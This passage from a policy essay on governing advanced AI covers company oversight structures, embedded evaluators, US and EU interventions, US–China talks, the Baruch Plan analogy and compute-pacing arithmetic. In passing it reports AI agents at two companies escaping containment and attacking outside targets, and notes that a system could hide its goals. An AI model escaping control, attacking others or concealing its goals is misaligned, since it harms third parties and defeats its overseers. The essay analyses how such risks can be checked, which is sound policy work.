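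Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly fulfils the pledge companies made in the White House accord but clearly falls short of Altman's own promise. He also welcomes it, because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. Both judgements seem right, and together they show that a voluntary check is weak because the company that made the promise also decides what it means.

Some evaluators have closer commercial ties to AI developers than others. Goodfire, which studies how neural networks work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Anthropic has engaged Accenture, a consultancy that helps businesses adopt AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. A large budget could pay for much better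 tests, but a firm that earns money when businesses adopt AI has more to lose from an alarming report than a non-profit does.

No evaluator at either company is publicly known to have the power to stop a training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Anthropic postponed its pretraining run about a month after METR published its findings, but the timing alone does not show that METR's work was the reason.

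### What governments have done

The fastest outside intervention came from the US government. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly created no licensing requirement, but OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Companies that saw Anthropic forced to withdraw its best models have good reason to cooperate voluntarily.

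This shows that a government can change a company's behaviour within days. It is harder to say whether this made anyone safer, partly because the administration has refused to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026). Checks before release would also have missed the summer's attacks, which happened while the companies were still testing their models.

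Europe has moved more slowly, under published rules. Since August 2 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office asked the two companies for information about the attacks in October because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. On December 6 Stanciuc reported that the Commission was still assessing their replies and might open formal investigations that month or in January.

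The investigations may fail because the AI Act may not apply to the attacks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Act exempts research and that lawyers dispute whether it covers attacks that occurred during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the attacks could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers who doubt that the Act applies are right, European law would not cover the stage at which some of the most serious failures occur.

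The maximum fine of 3% of yearly sales equals about 11 days' revenue. A company that expected to lose more than that by delaying a model might choose to pay the fine, so the power to keep a model off the European market is probably the stronger threat. The law had some effect before anyone could enforce it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices align with Californian and European rules. But it kept its older internal framework as the foundation, so the law may have affected OpenAI's explanations more than its practices.

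### Speed, independence and information

For a check on a company to be useful, the people responsible for it have to know what is happening, be willing to displease the company, and act in time. None of the checks tried so far clearly meets all three conditions.

| Check | Speed | Independence | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Dismissed Altman at once, but reversed within five days | Legally strong, but dependent on staff and investors | Poor, by one director's account |
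| OpenAI's managers, 2026 | Suspended the riskiest work immediately | None | The fullest of any |
| Anthropic's Trust | Indirect, through its choice of directors | No financial stake | Partly dependent on the company |
| METR at Anthropic | Published three weeks after Anthropic announced its access | High, apart from redactions | Close to an employee's |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four-month pilot | Can disclose limits, but OpenAI controls the scope | Selected models, records and staff |
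| US Commerce Department | Removed two models within days | High, but with political aims of its own | Not public |
| European Commission | No formal investigation four months after gaining its powers | High | Mostly what companies supply on request |

Managers know the most and can act fastest, but they have the most to lose from a delay. Governments can impose a delay on an unwilling company but learn of problems late. Embedded evaluators could help if they reported to a regulator that could order a halt, as the law Amodei proposed in November might allow. They would then need protection from the regulator too, since a government that wanted to win a race might ignore or suppress an alarming report.

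### What the record can support

These events involve a handful of decisions at two companies, and nobody can observe how August 2026 would have gone with OpenAI under a joint project or Anthropic without a Trust. The public record is also skewed, because companies announce the pauses they want credit for, while it omits cases where a trustee privately talks a chief executive out of a risky plan.

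The companies also chose most of these structures themselves, so it is hard to separate a structure's effect from the attitudes of the people who adopted it. Suppose half of all founders are careful. Careful founders set up a trust 80% of the time and pause after an incident 60% of the time, while the others do each 20% of the time. Companies with a trust would then pause after 52% of incidents, and companies without one would pause after 28%, even if the trusts had no effect.

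Outside interventions are therefore better evidence, and they mostly favour the institutional claim. Anthropic had to withdraw its models in June, and OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the non-profit's control. METR's disagreement with Anthropic also supports the claim, since it put on record a less reassuring judgement than the company's own. The contrast between the two evaluator programmes suggests that terms of access matter too, although a careful company may simply offer better terms.

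The agents' attacks support the technical claim. Two companies with different boards, owners and reputations lost control of agents in the same summer, and OpenAI had another containment failure a month after it tightened its safeguards. More representative directors would not have made those safeguards work. Both companies became more cautious after seeing evidence of danger, without any known order from a board or a government. This is encouraging for failures that companies can see, but a system that hides its goals may not produce such evidence.

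The 2023 dismissal doesn't clearly support either side. It shows that a board can lose to its own employees. Joint projects could face the same problem, because governments that overruled a laboratory's scientists would still need somebody to run it. OpenAI's new reviews may provide a better test. So far the company has paused after its own systems failed, but it has not shown publicly that its reviewers can reject a safety case when nothing has gone wrong and a rival is about to release a better model.

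## Whether rival states can agree in time

A company's reviewers could more easily reject a risky model if the company's foreign rivals had also agreed to wait. Most plans for a halt, and the more ambitious plans for a joint project, need the United States and China to reach such an agreement before anyone builds superintelligence. Governments faced a similar problem in 1946, when only one country had the atomic bomb and others were likely to build one.

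### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written for the US State Department, concluded that inspection alone would not prevent a nuclear arms race, because a civilian nuclear programme gives a government much of what it needs to make bombs. The report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants. The plants would be in many countries, so a government that seized those on its own territory would alert everyone else without gaining much of a lead.

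The financier Bernard Baruch presented an amended version to the United Nations in June. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country be able to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only after the authority was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out how to check compliance. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. Under Baruch's plan, it would have had to open its territory to inspectors from a body with a Western majority while the United States still had bombs. Stalin was already building his own bomb. A UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without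 Soviet consent.

The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. By 1957 the American arsenal had grown from nine bombs to about 5,500. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work that July, 11 years after Baruch's speech. It was much weaker than the body he had proposed. It could inspect civilian programmes but could not own the world's uranium or limit the great powers' arsenals.

One interpretation of this history is that agreement was impossible. Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the terms, and a closed dictatorship was very unlikely to let foreigners run its mines. Another interpretation is that the Americans made a bad offer. Baruch made the veto a central issue, even though punishing a great power would have meant war whether or not it had a veto. The United States also tested two bombs in the Pacific in July, during the negotiations.

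*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) finds some support for both interpretations. Radical plans for international control won broad support after 1945, which suggests that a frightening technology can make governments consider ideas they would normally dismiss. But the support was often tenuous or cynical. Some Americans backed international control because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame. Zaidi and Dafoe also think secrecy may have done harm, and they describe policymaking as more improvised than guided by a grand strategy.

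A better offer would probably not have persuaded Stalin to give up the bomb, but the dispute over who should move first is still instructive. Each government wanted the other to take the risky step first. Small alternating steps would have reduced that risk. If two countries take turns giving up a tenth of something and the deal collapses, neither has given up more than a tenth more than the other. AI companies could cut the compute they use for research in this way, with auditors checking each cut. Other concessions cannot be reversed. Moscow could not have taken back the locations of its factories once inspectors knew them, and a company cannot take back an algorithm it has shared.

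China is also in a stronger position than the Soviet Union was in 1946, because it already has nuclear weapons and capable AI developers. It therefore has less to fear from negotiating, though it would have more to give up.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes that meeting more as preparation than as an attempt to produce results. Six months later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the governments held no further dialogue on AI safety for two years after the May 2024 meeting, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

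Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, saying that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". Such a protocol is a promising place to start, because neither government gains if terrorists get a powerful model, and preventing that doesn't require either country to slow its AI development.

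In July, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wanted governments to have the option of slowing development because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary. In the stag hunt, a hunter is likewise more likely to stay at his post if he knows that the others are worried too.

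When Xi visited Washington in September, the US and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. They had held a first exchange on AI during trade talks that month, according to China's commerce ministry (Qin, 2026, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official announcements side by side. They match closely, but the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not necessarily about AI that far exceeds human abilities.

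An incident channel could prevent a war that neither side wants. If escaped American AI agents attacked Chinese power stations, a quick call might persuade Beijing that Washington had not ordered it. However, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. A channel is also useless if one side does not answer, as when China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, therefore argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency.

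The governments had promised another exchange by November. Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The presidents met for an hour on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

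The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would extend the 2024 understanding well beyond nuclear weapons. But the Chinese state news agency's report of the meeting does not mention such an agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. Having a person approve a list of targets in a few seconds would satisfy the agreement as Bessent described it.

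The presidents discussed AI in November. Neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese one describes a separate session of officials or an exchange of testing methods, so it is unclear whether the dialogue itself took place.

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent saw no contradiction, saying the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". He may be right about that agreement, but a limit on AI development would restrict the competition itself.

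### Principles and binding limits

Trump showed little interest in such a limit. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). His position had softened a little since September, when he called fears about AI a hoax, but he is unlikely to accept robust regulation from abroad while he opposes it at home.

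China has not offered a limit either. Its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September call for a slower pace as "fearmongering". In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026), Leicht and Singer attribute that response partly to a fear that the United States wants to contain China's economy. Singer thinks China's position could change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. That seems plausible, since Amodei changed his mind after seeing what American models did. But it also means Beijing may become interested in a limit only after Chinese models have become more dangerous.

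Other countries have been more active. According to Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared at the United Nations in September that AI must stay under human control. The same week, a UN scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

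The General Assembly had created that panel in August 2025, together with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member state. The panel can give governments a shared account of the evidence, which they will need if they are to agree on a limit. But neither body covers military uses of AI or can tell a country what to do.

The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a smaller group of large economies that includes both rivals, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would set out principles on human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use, and disclosure of risks and incidents. If leaders signed it, a government that hid a serious incident would at least be breaking a commitment. The compact would not limit capabilities, so it would not by itself slow anyone's AI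 development.

| What happened in 2026 | Kind of step | Must anyone slow development? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Talks | No |
| Declaration by 22 countries | Principle | No |
| Human involvement in major military operations, by the American account | Principle | No |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Evidence and talks | No |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed principles | No |

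CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts valued the September summit, despite the lack of a breakthrough, because working groups can stop disputes from escalating. This helps prevent war, but it does much less to prevent a company from losing control of an AI in its own data centre, which could happen even while the two governments are on good terms. Talks could still lead to limits later, and officials will struggle to write a treaty if they have never compared the testing methods it depends on.

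Some countries have also begun forming a separate group. In November the United States and nine others signed a declaration on AI. When asked about it, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). A coalition of democracies may be quicker to form than an agreement with China, but this reaction suggests that the coalition could make such an agreement harder to reach.

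### What restraint would cost the United States

Some American officials resist limits because they expect China to overtake the United States. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, a summary of research for Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that this fear is based on the wrong measure of the lead. American companies are only a few months ahead in research, but the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Companies could therefore cap the compute they use for research and still sell and use their existing models.

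The gap between individual companies is smaller. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed up in proportion, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so Parrack estimates that the American company would advance about 1.9 times as fast from the same starting point. Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, which takes the square root of the compute ratio, gives nearly the same figure. By that rule, the American company could cut its research compute by about 70% and still match the Chinese company's speed. A year's worth of its progress would then take 23 months, leaving nearly a year more for safety work.

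The earlier estimate, that American developers can gain only as much time as their lead, assumed that both sides would advance equally fast at full speed. If Parrack is right, the United States can gain more time without letting China catch up. The table applies the square-root rule to different compute advantages.

| American company's compute, relative to its Chinese rival's | Its research speed, relative to its rival's | How far it could slow without losing ground |
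|---|---|---|
| 7 times | 2.6 times | To 38% of full speed |
| 3.5 times (Parrack's estimate) | 1.9 times | To 53% |
| 1.75 times | 1.3 times | To 76% |
| Equal | Equal | Not at all |

Parrack adds that going more slowly may sacrifice very little. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace that avoided such failures might even be as fast as rushing. Companies could also use the compute they took away from research to run finished models. If China spent half its compute on research and the United States spent the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for other uses (8.5 units against 0.5).

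Parrack acknowledges an important weakness in the argument. If China can steal model weights, copy algorithms or train its models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), it can gain months of progress almost immediately. A 2024 RAND report found that leading companies were not on track to protect themselves against a determined state. Parrack would use some of the time gained by pacing to improve their security.

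Copying may already be having a large effect. If American companies did research 1.9 times as fast and China learned nothing from them, the gap should widen by most of a year every year. Recent estimates still put it at four to nine months, so it has not obviously widened that much. One explanation is that Chinese developers make up much of the difference by learning from American models and papers. In that case, slower American progress would slow China too, which would make pacing safer than the table suggests. But theft of the newest model would still erase the lead, however fast the two sides were moving.

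Smuggling, rented data centres and Chinese-made chips could also shrink the compute advantage, though Bessent thinks China's chip industry is probably many years behind. China could concentrate its chips in a single national project, which would bring that project much closer in compute to the largest American company. More efficient algorithms would help whichever side was short of chips.

Beijing may find the same figures alarming. Parrack writes that nine times the compute would let the United States deploy several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker, but a Chinese general would presumably count those defenders as potential attackers. China would also be reluctant to fix a nine-to-one ratio in a treaty if, as Salib argues, it will not accept permanent second place. So the compute advantage means the United States would lose less by slowing down alone, but it also makes a treaty harder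 to get unless the United States offers China some prospect of catching up.

Coordination faces other obstacles besides cost. According to Leicht, companies first need a common standard for what counts as paced research, such as a capability threshold or a share of compute. They then need a way to check compliance. They also need a government willing to remove legal barriers to coordination, bind companies that refuse to take part, and extend the arrangement to other countries. In September he judged that Trump was not interested and that Congress was unlikely to act in time. He also warned that if even one major developer ignored the standard, the danger would be almost as great as without it. Singer adds that the science of verification is young and that nobody yet knows which methods would be most useful.

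Amodei is also doubtful about a treaty. In a post on December 6, quoted in International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), he opposed a pause by Anthropic or the United States alone but said he would support a truly global and verifiable one that included China. He thought the chances of that were "very low", especially of making it last, but said "we should try".

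He considers a looser slowdown more realistic. Democracies would regulate how fast their own companies develop AI, and use export controls, better security and measures against distillation to hold China back. He expects the Chinese Communist Party to slow its companies somewhat anyway, because AI threatens its political control as the country's technology industry once did. The two governments would negotiate only a few things, such as incident hotlines and bans on the most horrific military uses.

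Much of this plan doesn't require China's agreement, which makes it easier to start. But the plan depends on China staying behind, and the measures that keep it behind may persuade Chinese leaders that the slowdown is meant to contain them. Amodei's company would also benefit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors. That doesn't make his estimate of what China would accept wrong, but governments should test it by making a serious offer.

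### Treaties against doubling times

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) gives a rough measure of how much AI changes during a negotiation. The evaluators record how long a task takes a skilled person, then find the length at which a model succeeds half the time. On mostly software tasks, that length is doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models have reached up to 27 hours. After t months at that rate, it would be

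27 × 2^(t/3.6) hours.

The next table applies this formula to the time some earlier agreements took. The last column converts hours into working time at 40 hours a week.

| Agreement | Time taken | Tasks AI could complete by the end, if the trend continued |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on notifying nuclear accidents, after the Chernobyl disaster | 6 months | 2 weeks |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, after the Cuban missile crisis | 11 months | 6 weeks |
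| Intelsat's interim agreements | 2 years | 16 months |
| CERN's founding convention | 33 months | More than 7 years |
| International Atomic Energy Agency, after the Baruch Plan | 11 years | Too far ahead to estimate |

The longer projections are not forecasts. The trend could change, and a system that can finish a year of programming may not be able to run a company or overthrow a government. But even the two-year row implies that a threshold that seemed cautious when talks began could be far too high by the time anyone signed, so a treaty would need a quick procedure for changing its own limits.

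Waiting for a new institution is therefore risky even if it would work well. Suppose superintelligence were equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next five years. An agreement that took one year would come too late in 20% of cases, one that took three years in 60%, and one that took 11 years in all of them. If the window were ten years instead of five, the first two figures would be 10% and 30%. Negotiations on autonomous weapons have been slow. Governments discussed them for 13 years before agreeing, in November 2026, to start developing rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. They have two more years to write a text and have not decided whether it will be binding.

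Until rival states agree, national laws and company commitments have to provide protection, and they can also give negotiators more time. If they stretched the doubling time from 3.6 months to 7.2, AI would take two years to make the gains it now makes in one. Aguirre asks every country to start with measures it can take alone, including licensing AI companies, imposing liability for serious harm and barring unsafe products from its market. A country with a large market could influence foreign companies this way without a treaty, but it could not stop a state willing to give up the sales.

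Supporters of a treaty can reply that these comparisons include too much peacetime diplomacy, and that governments move faster when they are frightened. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and signed the test ban less than two months after that. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, a convention on reporting nuclear accidents was in force by October. AI has already frightened some governments, and a worse attack than the one on Hugging Face might make many more of them willing to accept limits.

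In both nuclear examples, speed also depended on earlier work. Diplomats had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958. In 1986 they had the International Atomic Energy Agency to host the talks, and its year-old guidelines on reporting accidents to work from. Even so, governments agreed on communication much sooner than on limits. The superpowers did not cap their long-range missiles until 1972, and governments did not adopt a binding convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994.

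A shock can also make rivals race harder. Less than six months after learning of the first Soviet atomic test, President Truman told his scientists to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. If an AI disaster seemed to show how powerful a rival's systems were, some leaders would want the same systems.

Governments can make the better response more likely by doing some of the work beforehand, as the companies' employees requested in July. They could fund verification, draft limits with the numbers left blank, and decide who would host inspectors. Trump and Xi, who are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, could settle which AI incidents each country must report and how soon, and have officials rehearse a call. None of this would require either country to slow down, and it would give negotiators a working channel if an accident later persuaded both governments that they had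 to slow down.
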